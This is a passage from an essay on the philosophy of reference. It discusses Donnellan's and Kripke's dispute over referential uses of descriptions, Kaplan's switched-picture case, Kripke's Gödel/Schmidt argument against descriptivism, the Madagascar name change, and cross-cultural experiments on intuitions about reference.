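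A defender of Russell might reply that they *could* do so, and that this possibility makes the frequency of referential uses compatible with his theory. Reimer answers that the same reasoning would rule out dead metaphors. Suppose that "to incense" once meant only to perfume with incense, and people then began to use it as a metaphor for making someone angry. The metaphor is now dead, and the word has two literal meanings. But we can imagine a community that goes on using the word for anger while its only literal meaning is still the old one. If that possibility were enough to defend an analysis, we could never show that any metaphor had become a second meaning.

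Ramachandran and Rosental think Reimer's theory has problems, and neither believes that descriptions are ambiguous. They still conclude that her side, unlike Russell's, has an explanation of why referential uses are so common.

Russell's defenders may have an explanation. People mostly talk about things they know, and a phrase that applies to exactly one thing is especially useful to someone who knows which thing it is. But even if Reimer's argument succeeded, it would not rescue Donnellan's claim about misdescriptions. The description fits in most referential uses, and English could have a convention for those uses without having one that lets "her husband" refer to a lover. Reimer herself says that when the intended referent does not fit the description, the speaker has literally expressed nothing, true or false.

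### Which man is "he"?

Kripke also cites as evidence the ways a listener could reply to the remark about the husband. A friend who knows the family might say, "No, he isn't. The man you're referring to isn't her husband." Here "he" refers to the cruel husband. But the friend could equally well say, "He is kind to her, but he isn't her husband", where "he" refers to the lover.

Both replies sound natural. If the speaker's intention had made "her husband" stand for the lover, the first reply should sound odd, because nothing said so far would have stood for the husband. Kripke's explanation is that a pronoun can pick up either the semantic referent or the speaker's referent of an earlier phrase.

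Someone on Donnellan's side could say that "he" in the first reply is short for "her husband", which the friend uses attributively, so the reply shows only what the friend meant by the phrase, not what it stood for when the first speaker used it. This answer seems available, so the argument is not decisive. But the same pair of replies is possible when someone takes Smith for Jones. A neighbour can say, "No, he isn't, he's away this week", or "He is raking the leaves, but he isn't Jones." Nobody thinks "Jones" has changed its reference here, so the fact that "he" can refer to the lover is not evidence that "her husband" has changed its reference either.

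### Taking back the name

It can be unclear whether someone has made a mistake about a person or is using a name with a different meaning. To tell these apart, Kripke asks whether the speaker would stop using the name for that person once told the facts. The two onlookers would stop calling the man "Jones" as soon as they learned that he was Smith, so they were using "Jones" as a name for Jones and had misapplied it. But if "Jones" were Smith's nickname, someone who called him that would have no reason to stop.

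Kripke notes that speaker's reference can become semantic reference over time if a community habitually uses the name that way. If a whole village has taken Smith for Jones for thirty years and keeps calling him "Jones" after learning the truth, "Jones" is presumably his name by then.

Once corrected, the onlookers would withdraw the name but probably not what they had said about the man. They might naturally reply, "So it's Smith who is raking the leaves." Whether people would give up a word is good evidence of what it means in their speech. To find out whom they had in mind, we also need to know which of their claims they would keep and whom they would then apply them to.

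Kripke observes that a speaker can also have mixed motives and refer partly to one person and partly to another. Suppose an onlooker who has complained for years about Jones's idleness sees the man with the rake and says, "Jones is finally doing some work." Seeing Smith prompted the remark, but the onlooker said "finally" because of memories of Jones. On learning that the man is Smith, the onlooker might keep the claim that he is working and drop the rest. It would be arbitrary to say that the remark was only about Smith or only about Jones, unless one of the speaker's intentions had priority.

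### Are descriptions enough like names?

The leaf-raking case counts against Donnellan only if a misused description is relevantly like a misused name. Kanterian (2011) argues in *Kripke's Metalinguistic Apparatus and the Analysis of Definite Descriptions* that the parallel supports Kripke only if descriptions are designators (expressions that stand for things) in both attributive and referential uses.

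Russell's theory makes the parallel awkward. "Jones" stands for Jones, so it makes sense to contrast him with the man the speaker had in mind. But on Russell's analysis, "her husband" does not stand for anyone. Kripke can call the man who uniquely fits the description its semantic referent, though Russell's theory gives that man no such role in the meaning of the sentence.

Kanterian concludes that both Russell's supporters and his opponents have neglected a third option. Descriptions could always be designators, with a single meaning, and the two uses could still differ only in what speakers are doing. That would vindicate Kripke's explanation of the two uses but not Russell's analysis.

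The objection seems right about the parallel with names, but it does not help Donnellan with misdescriptions. It gives us no reason to think that "her husband" stands for the lover, whether the phrase stands for the cruel husband or merely fits him. It also does not affect the argument about the imaginary community, which concerns descriptions and does not mention names.

Salmon accepts Kripke's view that the referential use has no special effect on what a sentence means, but he objects that the leaf-raking case does not reproduce Donnellan's distinction for names. Someone who uses a description attributively need not have anyone in mind, whereas people who use the name "Jones" usually do, whether or not they have identified Jones correctly. So the contrast between using "Jones" correctly and incorrectly is more like the contrast between calling a woman's husband "her husband" and calling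 her lover "her husband".

For a name that people can use attributively, Salmon turns to an example from the philosopher David Kaplan. "Newman 1" is a name for whoever will be the first child born in the twenty-second century. At present, anyone who uses it can speak only of whoever that turns out to be. The child's parents will be able to use it with a particular baby in mind. Some philosophers would say that the name will then contribute something different to the meaning of a sentence, so this example would not give Kripke an easy argument against Donnellan. (Salmon himself thinks the name would mean the same in both uses.)

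Salmon also points out that a philosopher can give up Donnellan's claim about misdescriptions and still hold that referential uses matter to meaning, as Howard Wettstein did. On Wettstein's view, if the speaker has the real husband in mind, "Her husband is kind to her" expresses a claim about that man, rather than the claim that whoever is married to her is kind to her. This view leaves open what the sentence expresses when the speaker has the wrong man in mind, so the case of Smith and Jones does not count against it.

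### Loose talk and strict talk

Devitt also thinks that referential uses have a meaning of their own. Penco (2017), in *Donnellan's misdescriptions and loose talk*, calls him the main critic of Kripke's defence of Russell. But Devitt agrees with Kripke that speakers can't make a true claim with a sentence that misdescribes the person they have in mind. So even philosophers who accept Donnellan's distinction as part of the theory of meaning often reject his view of the husband case.

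Penco wants to defend that view. He takes Kripke to mean that the speaker says something false and thereby implies something true about the lover. He objects that an honest speaker who thinks the man is the husband does not intend to imply anything by saying something false. This is a fair objection to that version of Kripke's position. But speaker's reference, as Kripke defines it, requires only that the speaker wants to talk about someone and believes that the expression stands for him. It requires no implied message, and Kanterian notes that many referential uses have none.

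Penco suggests instead that everyday talk is loose. Nobody expects exact distances when someone draws a map to their house. Similarly, a speaker who says "her husband" does not usually claim to have seen a marriage certificate. In ordinary conversation, Penco suggests, the sentence is true if the man the speaker refers to is kind to her and it is reasonable to take him for her husband. In strict talk, such as evidence in court, it is false. A witness who knew that the man was her lover could describe him as "the person who is reasonably taken to be her husband", but might commit perjury by calling him "her husband".

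The requirement of reasonableness means that speakers can't, like Humpty Dumpty, make words mean whatever they choose. If someone calls the lover "her book" because he looks like an intellectual, listeners can't tell whom the speaker means. According to Penco, this speaker has the lover in mind but fails to refer to him in language.

Misdescription is probably not a kind of approximation, though. People who give a rough distance know that it is rough, and do not feel corrected when they hear the exact figure. But the speaker who said "her husband" would be surprised to learn that the man was her lover, and would probably say, "Oh, I was wrong about that." Penco's account also makes the remark true in Kripke's version, even though the woman does have a husband and he is cruel to her. That result is harder to accept than the same result in the case of the spinster.

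Scott Soames, whom Penco also discusses, allows for both judgements. Suppose someone says, "The man drinking champagne is a famous philosopher", of a philosopher who is drinking mineral water. Soames thinks the speaker has asserted a falsehood about the man's drink, but has also asserted that *this man* is a famous philosopher, which is true and may matter more. On this view, a person can assert something true with a sentence that is literally false. Penco complains that Soames takes for granted which man the speaker intended, without explaining what makes him the intended one.

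In conversation, the literal truth of a sentence may matter much less than whom the speaker means. Leth (2020), in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, argues that hearers are always concerned with speaker's reference and have no use for semantic reference. Leth holds that hearers accept the speaker's account of the referent when they are cooperating, and go by their own when they are in conflict with the speaker.

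Hearers can mistake whom the speaker means, because they rely on cues. In *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, Smit (2018) introduces a third kind of reference, "public reference", which is to whatever the cues available to everyone indicate that the speaker is referring to. In the husband case, the speaker's glance and the couple's behaviour probably indicate the lover. If the speaker nodded towards him while thinking of a man at the next table, the public referent would be the lover but the speaker's referent would be the other man. Our sense that someone has said something true about a person may therefore depend on the cues as well as the speaker's intention.

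Kripke and Donnellan both assume that the speaker has a particular man in mind. Kripke does so when he defines the speaker's referent as what the speaker wishes to talk about, and Donnellan does so when he says that the speaker is right about that man. They disagree about whether "Her husband is kind to her" is true when that man is kind to her but her husband is not.

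## The picture behind the speaker: when an agent's intentions conflict

In most of Donnellan's and Kripke's examples, the speaker can see the person they have in mind. In a case from David Kaplan's *Dthat*, a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has hung for years in one place on Kaplan's wall. Without turning round to look, Kaplan points to that place and says, "That's a picture of one of the century's greatest philosophers." But someone has replaced Carnap's picture with one of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice-president.

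Kaplan intended to talk about the picture of Carnap, the picture hanging in that place, and the picture he was pointing at. He thought these were all the same picture. In his story the last two are the same, but they would be different pictures if his aim were poor and he pointed at a landscape hanging next to the picture of Agnew.

| Kaplan intends to talk about | In the original case | If his aim is also poor |
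|---|---|---|
| the picture of Carnap | Carnap's picture, wherever it is now | Carnap's picture |
| the picture in that place | Agnew's picture | Agnew's picture |
| the picture he is pointing at | Agnew's picture | the landscape |

Kripke's distinction between general and specific intentions doesn't settle which of Kaplan's intentions determines what he refers to, because more than one of them concerns what he wants to talk about on this occasion.

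### From the gesture to the intention behind it

Kaplan first concluded that he had said something false about Agnew's picture. The audience had no other natural way to take his words and gesture, although the prankster who switched the pictures would know what he had meant to say. Kaplan had failed to say what he intended. He understood his words but was mistaken about which picture was on the wall.

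He did not think the gesture could settle everything, though. As Reimer (1992) explains in *Three Views of Demonstrative Reference*, someone who points at a dog also points at its coat, and perhaps at a flea on the coat. If the remark is about the dog, that seems to be because the speaker intended to talk about the dog. On this view, an intention can select one of the things in the path of the gesture, but it can't make the remark refer to a picture somewhere else.

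Reimer defends a version of this view but sees a difficulty in it. Kaplan's finger also pointed at a frame and a sheet of glass. If he intended to talk about Carnap's picture, which wasn't there, why was his remark about Agnew's picture and not the frame? An obvious answer is that he also intended to talk about whatever picture was hanging there. In that case, the gesture carried out one of his intentions while defeating another.

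In "Afterthoughts" (1989), Kaplan changed his mind about the role of pointing. On his new view, which Seltzer quotes in *Demonstrative Reference*, a "directing intention" fixes what the speaker refers to, at least when the speaker perceives the thing. Pointing only helps others recognize this intention, as speaking slowly and loudly helps them understand, and has no effect on the reference. Kaplan applies this to Donnellan's party. A guest who has learned that it is rude to point can't just ask "Who is that man?", because nobody would know which man. So the guest mentions the martini, and the description shows others which man is meant, as pointing would.

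Reimer thinks that a straightforward application of the new view implies that the remark was about Carnap's picture, and finds this counterintuitive. But the view may not have this result. Kaplan was not perceiving either picture, so the view may not cover this case. If it does, we still have to decide which intention directed his pointing. Kaplan wanted to talk about Carnap's picture, but the intention that guided his arm was to point at a place on the wall.

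### What the speaker wants the audience to recognise

Bach (1992), in *Paving the Road to Reference*, offers a way to choose between these intentions by defining "referential intention" more narrowly than an intention to talk about a thing. The speaker must intend the audience to identify the thing by thinking of it in a certain way, and must intend them to recognise this intention. Kaplan expected his audience to look where he was pointing, not to identify the picture by thinking of it as Carnap's. So the intention that counts was about the picture behind him, which was Agnew's, and what he said about it was false. Bach accepts that Kaplan had Carnap's picture in mind and intended to talk about it, but holds that this intention did not determine the reference.

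Bach treats an example of Reimer's in the same way. Reimer goes back to a shared office, sees her keys next to her officemate's, grabs the wrong ones and says, "These are mine." She wants the officemate to take "these" to mean the keys in her hand, so she has said something false about the officemate's keys.

In another of Reimer's examples, several dogs are playing in a park. Reimer says "That dog is Fido", but sudden paralysis keeps her from pointing. Bach thinks she fails to refer to any dog, because she wanted the audience to think of the dog she was pointing at, and she wasn't pointing at one. If Fido had been the only dog in the park, or if someone had just mentioned him, she could have referred to him without a gesture.

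Seltzer objects that this makes the theory true by definition. If a pointing speaker always intends to refer to whatever he or she is pointing at, no gesture could conflict with that intention. Seltzer adds that, by the same reasoning, someone who says "Smith" with Jones clearly in mind must have intended to refer to Smith.

Bach can answer the point about names, at least when "Smith" is a slip of the tongue. The speaker thinks they said "Jones" and expects the audience to think of the person with that name. Seltzer's main complaint is harder to answer, because Bach does say that a gesture cannot override the intention, on the ground that the intention is to refer to the thing demonstrated. But the theory still has some content, since we apply it by asking what the speaker expected the audience to go by, which need not be a gesture.

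The more serious limitation of Bach's test is that it applies only to communication. Suppose Kaplan is alone and merely thinks, "That picture behind me is of a great philosopher." He still has several intentions or thoughts that he wrongly takes to be about one picture, but none is meant for an audience, so the test cannot select among them.

### What the cues indicate

Some philosophers explain reference without appealing to the speaker's intentions. According to Reimer, Howard Wettstein holds that "that" refers to whatever is indicated by the cues the speaker appears to be relying on, including gestures and the rest of the sentence. On this view, the speaker in the picture case refers to Agnew's picture, but Reimer offers a counterexample. A speaker sees two dogs at a distance, mistakes Spot for Fido, nods vaguely towards them both and tells Fido's owner, "That's your dog Fido." The best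 cue to which dog the speaker means is the phrase "your dog Fido", so Wettstein's view implies that the remark is about Fido and is true. But the speaker plainly seems to have said something false about Spot.

Smit holds that the cues determine the public referent, which may differ from what the words stand for. Suppose someone says "the richest man in the world" when that man is Carlos Slim. Everything about the conversation suggests that the speaker means Bill Gates, but the speaker thinks the richest man is Warren Buffett and wants to talk about him. Slim is the semantic referent, Gates the public referent and Buffett the speaker's referent.

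Smit uses a variant of Kripke's champagne example to test when we feel that someone has said something true. Bob glances towards a happy teetotaller and says that the man over there drinking champagne is happy. But Bob is hallucinating and trying to talk about Donald, who is somewhere else and happens to be happy too. Smit expects that nobody will feel that Bob has said something true about Donald, even though Donald is the speaker's referent.

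One explanation Smit considers is that we get this feeling only when the speaker's referent and the public referent are the same. This fits the husband case, where both are the lover, and would also help explain Kaplan's case. Kaplan's remark would have been true of Carnap's picture, but it doesn't strike most people as a truth about that picture, perhaps because a visitor would suppose he was talking about Agnew's.

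But not every audience would suppose this. If everyone in the room remembers the old picture, they will guess that Kaplan means that one. The public referent can therefore change with the audience, even if nothing changes in Kaplan's mind. So we can't use it to say what he intended, although it is a good guide to what his listeners could reasonably think he intended.

### Does an intention to refer explain anything?

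Mario Gómez-Torrente thinks that conflicting intentions can leave a speaker without a determinate referent, because it is very hard to say what would make one intention override the others. Devitt (2021), in *The irrelevance of intentions to refer*, replies that the problem arises only because philosophers use intentions to explain reference.

Devitt's main argument is that such intentions are redundant. Suppose that Anne, who is trapped in a zoo cage with a crocodile, says, "This is a pretty bad situation." She is expressing a thought about her situation. On the view Devitt attacks, she also needs an intention to use "this" to refer to that situation. But something must connect that intention to the situation. If it is a description she has in mind, the same description could have connected her original thought to the situation without the intention. If it is her perception of the situation,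 perception could have done the same.

Devitt himself holds that the word and the gesture refer separately. Kaplan's "that" refers to Carnap's picture because the thought he was expressing came from seeing that picture many times, which would make his words true. By convention, his gesture refers to something he has in mind that is also in the area he points to, but nothing meets both conditions. To argue that gestures can refer without words, Devitt imagines a woman at an identity parade who is asked who mugged her. She silently points at one of the men, and this refers to him just as giving his name would.

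Pavese and Radulescu give an example in *Intentionalism out of control* that could be used to reply to Devitt, though they use it in a different argument. Someone says "That is larger than that" while pointing at one animal and then at another. The speaker can see both and has both in mind. A general intention to use "that" for animals would not connect each "that" with the right animal. The speaker seems to need a separate intention for each use of the word.

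This example is probably the best case for the view that reference requires an intention to refer, but Devitt has an answer. He says that having a thing in mind, in the relevant sense, requires only that the part of the thought that causes the word be about that thing. The speaker's thought has one part for each animal, and each part could produce its own "that" without any further thought about reference. If so, the example does not show that reference requires such an intention.

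Devitt is probably right that we cannot explain how thoughts get their objects by adding another thought, but he still has to deal with conflict. In one of Gómez-Torrente's examples, a man in a forest looks at the top of one tree while touching the trunk of another, thinks they are the same tree, and says, "This is a tree with such a nice trunk." The speaker's causal links conflict here, rather than his intentions, and Devitt concludes that "this" partly refers to each tree and does not determinately refer to either. Devitt also needs a rule for which link takes priority when one is older than the other. If Reimer sees only her officemate's keys and mistakes them for hers, her thought has links to both sets, and Devitt says that what she sees now trumps what she saw before.

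### How much authority speakers have

The dispute about Kaplan's picture is partly about whether speakers decide what they refer to. Pavese and Radulescu distinguish several positions. Strong intentionalists say the speaker's intention alone settles the reference. Moderate intentionalists add conditions, such as the audience being able to work out what the speaker means. Conventionalists say the rules of the language and the context settle it, whatever the speaker intends.

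Una Stojnić and colleagues defend conventionalism with the case of a speaker who means to point at Ann while saying "She is happy", but whose arm gets stuck and ends up pointing at Sue. They think the speaker has said that Sue is happy. Pavese and Radulescu disagree, because an arm getting stuck is not an act by the speaker. If reference didn't require an act, ants that happened to form the word "this" on a beach could refer to something. This reply would not work for Kaplan's picture, because Kaplan moved his arm on purpose and did point at what was behind him.

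Pavese and Radulescu have their own examples of speakers who lack control. In one, Mariya, who knows very little English, wants to complain to the house administrator about her neighbour Davis. She sees Davis nearby but can't remember whether the English word she needs is "dada", "that" or "dodo". She picks "that" at random. Pavese and Radulescu think that she refers to Davis, but only by luck, like a novice at snooker who sinks a difficult shot. They conclude that a speaker's mental states help to determine reference even when the speaker doesn't control it.

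If they are right, speakers have less authority over their words than many intentionalists suppose. But Mariya's luck concerns the word. She was never in doubt about whom she wanted to complain about. Kaplan, by contrast, knew how to use "that" but mistook two things he intended to talk about for one.

Asking him which picture he meant wouldn't have helped before he turned round. He would have sincerely agreed both that he meant Carnap's picture and that he meant the picture behind him.

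### Which intention comes first

When intentions conflict, one may have priority. *Understanding the Intentions Behind the Referential/Attributive Distinction* uses this idea to repair Kripke's account, by counting a use of a description as referential when the specific intention is the primary or only one. We can also apply the labels "primary" and "secondary" to Kaplan's intentions, but then we need to know what makes one of them primary.

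We could rank Kaplan's intentions by asking which he had for the sake of another. He pointed at the wall in order to talk about Carnap's picture, so by this standard the intention about Carnap's picture is primary. By Bach's standard, the intention about the picture behind him is primary, because he wanted his audience to identify what he was talking about as the picture behind him. These answers are compatible if the first concerns what Kaplan was ultimately trying to do and the second concerns what he told his audience.

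Which intention takes priority can also depend on the purpose of the remark. Suppose Kaplan makes the same gesture but says, "That picture is covering the thermostat." If he then learned that the pictures had been switched, he would probably stand by the remark and apply it to Agnew's picture. If he had been praising the philosopher, he would apply the praise to Carnap's picture instead. So his reaction to the news is evidence of which intention mattered more to him.

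But sometimes his intentions may have had no ranking for his reaction to reveal. Suppose he had said, "That picture suits the room." He formed this opinion by looking at Carnap's picture, but he was also talking about what hangs on the wall now. While he thought there was only one picture, he had no reason to rank his intentions. If he now tells us that he meant Carnap's picture, he may be choosing between those intentions for the first time.

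## The man called Gödel: names used by people who are wrong about their bearers

Kaplan had looked at Carnap's picture for years before he pointed at Agnew's, but hardly anyone who talks about the logician Kurt Gödel ever saw him. Many people know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which means roughly that no consistent and usable set of axioms is enough to prove every truth about the whole numbers. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) asks whom these people would be talking about if Gödel had not proved it.

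In Kripke's invented story, a man named Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and has been credited with the proof ever since. Suppose a student who has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem decides to put flowers on Gödel's grave. The only description the student could give of Gödel, "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", fits Schmidt. But the student doesn't seem to intend to put flowers on Schmidt's grave.

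This is a problem for descriptivism, the view that a term refers to whatever fits the descriptions its user associates with it. Sider, in *Kripke against Descriptivism*, states Kripke's argument in three steps. With the details filled in, it goes like this:

1. According to descriptivism, if exactly one thing has most of the properties that a speaker associates with a name (counting the important ones for more), then the speaker uses the name to refer to that thing.
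2. The student associates only one property with "Gödel", that of having proved the incompleteness of arithmetic.
3. In the story, Schmidt has that property and nobody else does.
4. So if descriptivism is true, the student refers to Schmidt by saying "Gödel".
5. But the student refers to Gödel.
6. So descriptivism is false, at least if the associated properties are of this kind.

Kripke first defends step 5 by saying that it seems obvious, but he also gives examples of real mistakes. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the "Peano axioms" for the whole numbers. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, and that Peano credited him in a footnote that everyone ignored. People who say "Peano discovered the axioms" are therefore saying something false about Peano. If descriptivism were true, they would mean Dedekind by "Peano", so what they say would be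 true and we couldn't describe their mistake. Kripke also often heard people say that Einstein's greatest achievement was inventing the atomic bomb.

Sometimes people seem to use a name for whoever did what its bearer is credited with. A reader who asks what Aristotle meant in a certain passage may be asking about whoever wrote it, even if that wasn't Aristotle. Kripke compares this to mistaking Smith for Jones. The reader may in some sense be speaking of the real author, but "Aristotle" is still a name for Aristotle, because the reader would stop calling the author that on learning that Aristotle didn't write the passage.

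Kripke argues that descriptivists can't defend their view by appealing to Donnellan's referential use. On that proposal, "Gödel" is short for "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", used to pick out Gödel whether or not he proved it. Kripke replies that people give up a description used this way when they learn that it doesn't fit. If Gödel were exposed as a fraud, we would stop calling him the author of the theorem, but we would go on calling him "Gödel".

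### Too little information, or none that is true

Unlike the student, whose description fits the wrong man, some speakers have no description that fits just one person. Kripke's example is a man in the street who can say only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something". That description also fits Murray Gell-Mann and thousands of other people. Descriptivism implies that the name refers to nobody when this man uses it, yet if he asks whether Feynman is still alive, his question is about Feynman.

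Some descriptions only seem to single someone out. A person may say that Einstein was the man who discovered the theory of relativity and, when asked what that theory is, answer "Einstein's theory". This person identifies Einstein by the theory and the theory by Einstein, so the description doesn't pick out anyone.

Kripke then supposes that nobody proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Atoms scattered by chance over a piece of paper in the shape of a proof, and Gödel happened to be there. Kripke also supposes that this "proof" contains an error and that arithmetic is complete. The student's description now fits no one. The student's beliefs about Gödel may all be false, but they are still beliefs about Gödel. Similarly, biblical scholars can hold that Jonah was a real prophet without holding that anyone was swallowed by a big fish.

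### From link to link

In Kripke's alternative picture, other people connect the student's use of the name with Gödel, even if the student's beliefs don't. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends, who pass the name on to others. Someone at the far end of this chain can refer to the bearer without having met him or remembering where the name came from.

According to Kripke, each person in the chain who receives a name must "intend when he learns it to use it with the same ..." as the person who passed it on. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark, he has a causal connection with the emperor but lacks this intention, so he is not referring to the emperor when he calls the animal.

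The student only has to intend to use "Gödel" for whomever the teacher used it for. This intention contains no description of the bearer, so it can succeed no matter how little the student knows about him. If the teacher was using the name for Gödel, the student is too. The plan about the flowers presumably gets its object in the same way.

Speakers can even be wrong about the chain through which a name reached them. Suppose someone picked up the name "Cicero" from Smith and others, who use it for the Roman orator, but now thinks it came from Jones. The speaker doesn't know that Jones uses it for a German spy and has never heard of the orator. P. F. Strawson had suggested in a footnote that one person's reference can rely on another's, but Kripke takes him to require that speakers know whose reference they are relying on. In this case, the description "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'" would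 pick out the spy. Kripke holds that the speaker still refers to the orator, because reference depends on where the speaker actually got the name.

Kripke calls this account a better picture rather than a theory, and he gives cases in which a chain is not enough to fix reference. The name "Santa Claus" may lead back to a historical saint, but children who use it are probably not talking about him. In another case, a teacher wants to tell a class that somebody once squared the circle, and says "George Smith" because that is the first name to come to mind. The teacher's neighbour has that name, but Kripke doubts that the pupils now have a false belief about him. The account also takes for granted the idea that speakers intend to use a name with the same reference as the person they learned it from, so it doesn't explain reference in terms of something else.

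### Madagascar

Gareth Evans found a case in which people had the required intention and the name changed its bearer anyway. "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo took it for the name of the island and thought he was following local usage. *Proper name change* (1998) explains why this threatens Kripke's picture. The chain runs from the mainland to Marco Polo, and from him to us, so on that picture "Madagascar" should still name part of the mainland, but it now names the island.

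Kripke answers in an addendum to his book that a present intention to refer to something can override the older intention to preserve reference. People use names to communicate, and everyone now uses "Madagascar" for the island. But he sees that this answer needs a restriction, since otherwise the student's intention to speak of the man who proved the theorem would seem to make "Gödel" a name for Schmidt. Kripke says we must distinguish an intention to use a name for a certain object from a mere belief that the object alone has some property, and he leaves the distinction for further work.

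*Madagascar revisited* (Burgess 2014) explains the difference in terms of de re and de dicto attitudes, which seems right. Sailors who had landed on the island could intend to speak of *that island*, however they described it. The student has no such independent connection with Schmidt, only a belief that someone proved the theorem and that this person was Gödel. So only the Madagascar case involves a competing intention about a particular thing.

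Burgess dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century, long after Marco Polo. Kripke's withdrawal test helps explain why the name need not have changed its bearer as soon as Marco Polo misused it. If a local had corrected him the next day, he would probably have withdrawn the name, since he meant to use it as the locals did, but nobody would withdraw it now. When he made the mistake, he had two intentions that he thought agreed, to follow local usage and to speak of the island, so he was in much the same position as Kaplan pointing at the wall.

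According to *On Causal Theories of Proper Names* (Yang, 2017), Evans held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that people associate with it. This gives the right result for "Madagascar", because nearly everything people now associate with the name comes from the island. The implication for "Gödel" is less clear. The student's one piece of information comes from Gödel's false claim to the theorem, but it might also be traced to Schmidt, whose work made the claim believable.

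### Putting the chain into the description

Descriptivists might look for a better description for step 2. The student could use "Gödel" for the man to whom people commonly attribute the incompleteness theorem, which fits Gödel even in Kripke's story. But if most people now credit Dedekind with Peano's axioms, the same kind of description would make "Peano" refer to Dedekind when used by someone who still credits Peano, and that person is actually wrong about Peano. The description would also be circular if everyone relied on it, because people must already be able to refer to Gödel to attribute the theorem to him.

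A stronger reply uses Kripke's own picture. David Chalmers, Frank Jackson and others suggest that a speaker associates "Feynman" with a property such as being the person called "Feynman" by the people the speaker got the name from. The man in the street knows, at least implicitly, that Feynman has this property and Gell-Mann does not, even if he doesn't remember who those people were. The description fits Feynman even if everything else the man believes about him is false.

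Kripke considered descriptions such as "whoever my sources called 'Napoleon'". He objected that such a description would occur only to someone who had mastered a complex theory of reference, and that the theory, rather than the description, would then explain how the name refers. People who are asked who Napoleon was don't give this kind of answer.

Kipper and Soysal, in *A Kripkean Argument for Descriptivism*, reply that speakers needn't be able to state the property. They also argue that Kripke's own remarks about intentions commit him to descriptivism, by way of two principles:

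- **Sufficient intentions.** If a speaker intends to use a word for whatever has a certain property, the word refers to that in the speaker's usage, and it does so because of the intention. Kripke seems to accept this. He says that people can, if they want to, decide to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem, and that the London police did something similar with "Jack the Ripper".
- **Necessary intentions.** If a word refers to something because of an outside relation, such as a chain of communication, the speaker must intend to use the word for whatever stands in that relation. Kripke's requirement on people who receive a name seems to be an instance of this.

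Suppose that a chain makes "Gödel" refer to Gödel. By the second principle, the student intends to use the name for the person at the other end of the chain. Being at the other end is a property, so by the first principle, the name refers to Gödel because the student intends to use it for whoever has that property, which is what descriptivism requires.

To make this more plausible, Kipper and Soysal say that a speaker intends to use a word for the things with a certain property if the speaker is disposed to adjust the beliefs expressed with that word to any information about those things. They imagine Fritz, who has named his aardvark "Napoleon" and then learns that the animal he is walking is not the one he named. If he stops believing that he is walking Napoleon, he still intends to follow the original naming. If he goes on believing it, the name has probably changed its reference for him.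 Our reactions to Kripke's story are the same sort of evidence, since when we hear about the fraud, we conclude that Gödel was a thief, not that he died in Vienna. On this view, Kripke's examples show which property we associate with the name, as Jackson had argued, and so they support descriptivism instead of refuting it.

Devitt would reject the second principle, because he thinks speakers need the intention to borrow a name's reference only when they first acquire the name. Kipper and Soysal object that people could then never give an old word a new meaning. But Devitt could allow a speaker to do that by forming a new intention. It wouldn't follow that everyone who keeps the old meaning has to keep renewing the old intention.

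Kipper and Soysal consider a similar position, on which the chain fixes reference unless the speaker intends otherwise. They answer that no speaker is neutral, since a speaker who learns something about the person at the other end of the chain will either adjust the relevant beliefs or not. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the disposition to adjust them explains why the name refers as it does. If names refer by way of chains, a rational speaker who understands this will adjust beliefs just as Kipper and Soysal describe, so the disposition could instead be a result of how the name refers.

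The description may also need correcting. Suppose someone mishears Feynman's name and asks a friend about "Fineman". The people the speaker got the name from didn't call him that, but the question is still about him. A descriptivist could switch to "the person they were talking about", but this works only because those people were already referring to Feynman.

On both views, the student can refer to Gödel even if the famous deed and every other description the student has of the man himself are wrong. The two sides disagree about whether the student must understand, at least implicitly, how the name reached the student.

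### Asking people who John is talking about

Step 5 of Kripke's argument relies on a judgement that almost all philosophers share. *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (Machery, Mallon and colleagues, 2004) tested whether other people share it. Earlier psychological work had suggested that East Asians tend more to classify things by similarity, and Westerners to focus on causes, so the team predicted that Westerners would agree with Kripke more often than East Asians would.

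One study compared 31 Western students at Rutgers University in the United States with 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. All of them read four stories in English. In one, John has learned only that Gödel proved the incompleteness theorem, but Gödel stole it from Schmidt. The students were asked whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic or the person who got hold of the manuscript and claimed credit for it. A second story had the same plot but concerned a Chinese astronomer, Tsu Ch'ung Chih. The other two resembled the case of Jonah. In one of these, German pupils learn about a fierce King Attila, but the legend grew out of tales about a gentle nobleman called Raditra, and nothing true is left in it.

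Each participant scored one point for every answer that agreed with Kripke, up to two points for each pair of stories.

| Type of story | Western average | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| Jonah | 1.23 | 1.32 |

About 57% of the Western answers to the Gödel stories agreed with Kripke, against about 32% of the Chinese answers. The difference on the Jonah stories was not statistically significant. Machery and colleagues concluded that philosophers can't assume everyone shares their intuitions about reference. They also stressed the disagreement within each group. About 43% of the Western answers went against Kripke.

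In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon and colleagues went further and urged philosophers to stop drawing philosophical conclusions from theories of reference. In *What Kripke Should have Said*, Stanley (2008) thought the result mattered much less, since the Gödel story was only one of Kripke's many arguments against descriptivism.

Critics also objected that the question was ambiguous. "Talking about" could mean whom the name refers to or whom John has in mind, and these may differ, as when someone mistakes Smith for Jones. A participant might think that "Gödel" is the thief's name but that John, who cares only about the theorem, is in a sense talking about its author. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood found that participants could also read the question from John's point of view or from that of the narrator, who knows about the theft. Later surveys tried to remove such ambiguities,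 and most produced the same overall pattern of answers.

A meta-analysis published in 2021 pooled 13 studies with 4,691 participants. In versions of the Gödel story that kept to the original design, 55% of Western answers and 36% of East Asian answers agreed with Kripke. Where studies allowed a direct comparison, Westerners were 1.36 times as likely to give his answer (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.54). With every type of story and wording included, the ratio fell to 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27). The results varied so much between studies that a new one could easily find no difference (predicted range 0.96 to 1.44). Specifying that the question was about the narrator's point of view seemed to increase agreement with Kripke in both groups, though only six tests used that wording. There seems to be a modest cultural difference on the Gödel story, but nobody has a good explanation of why it appears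 in some studies and not others.

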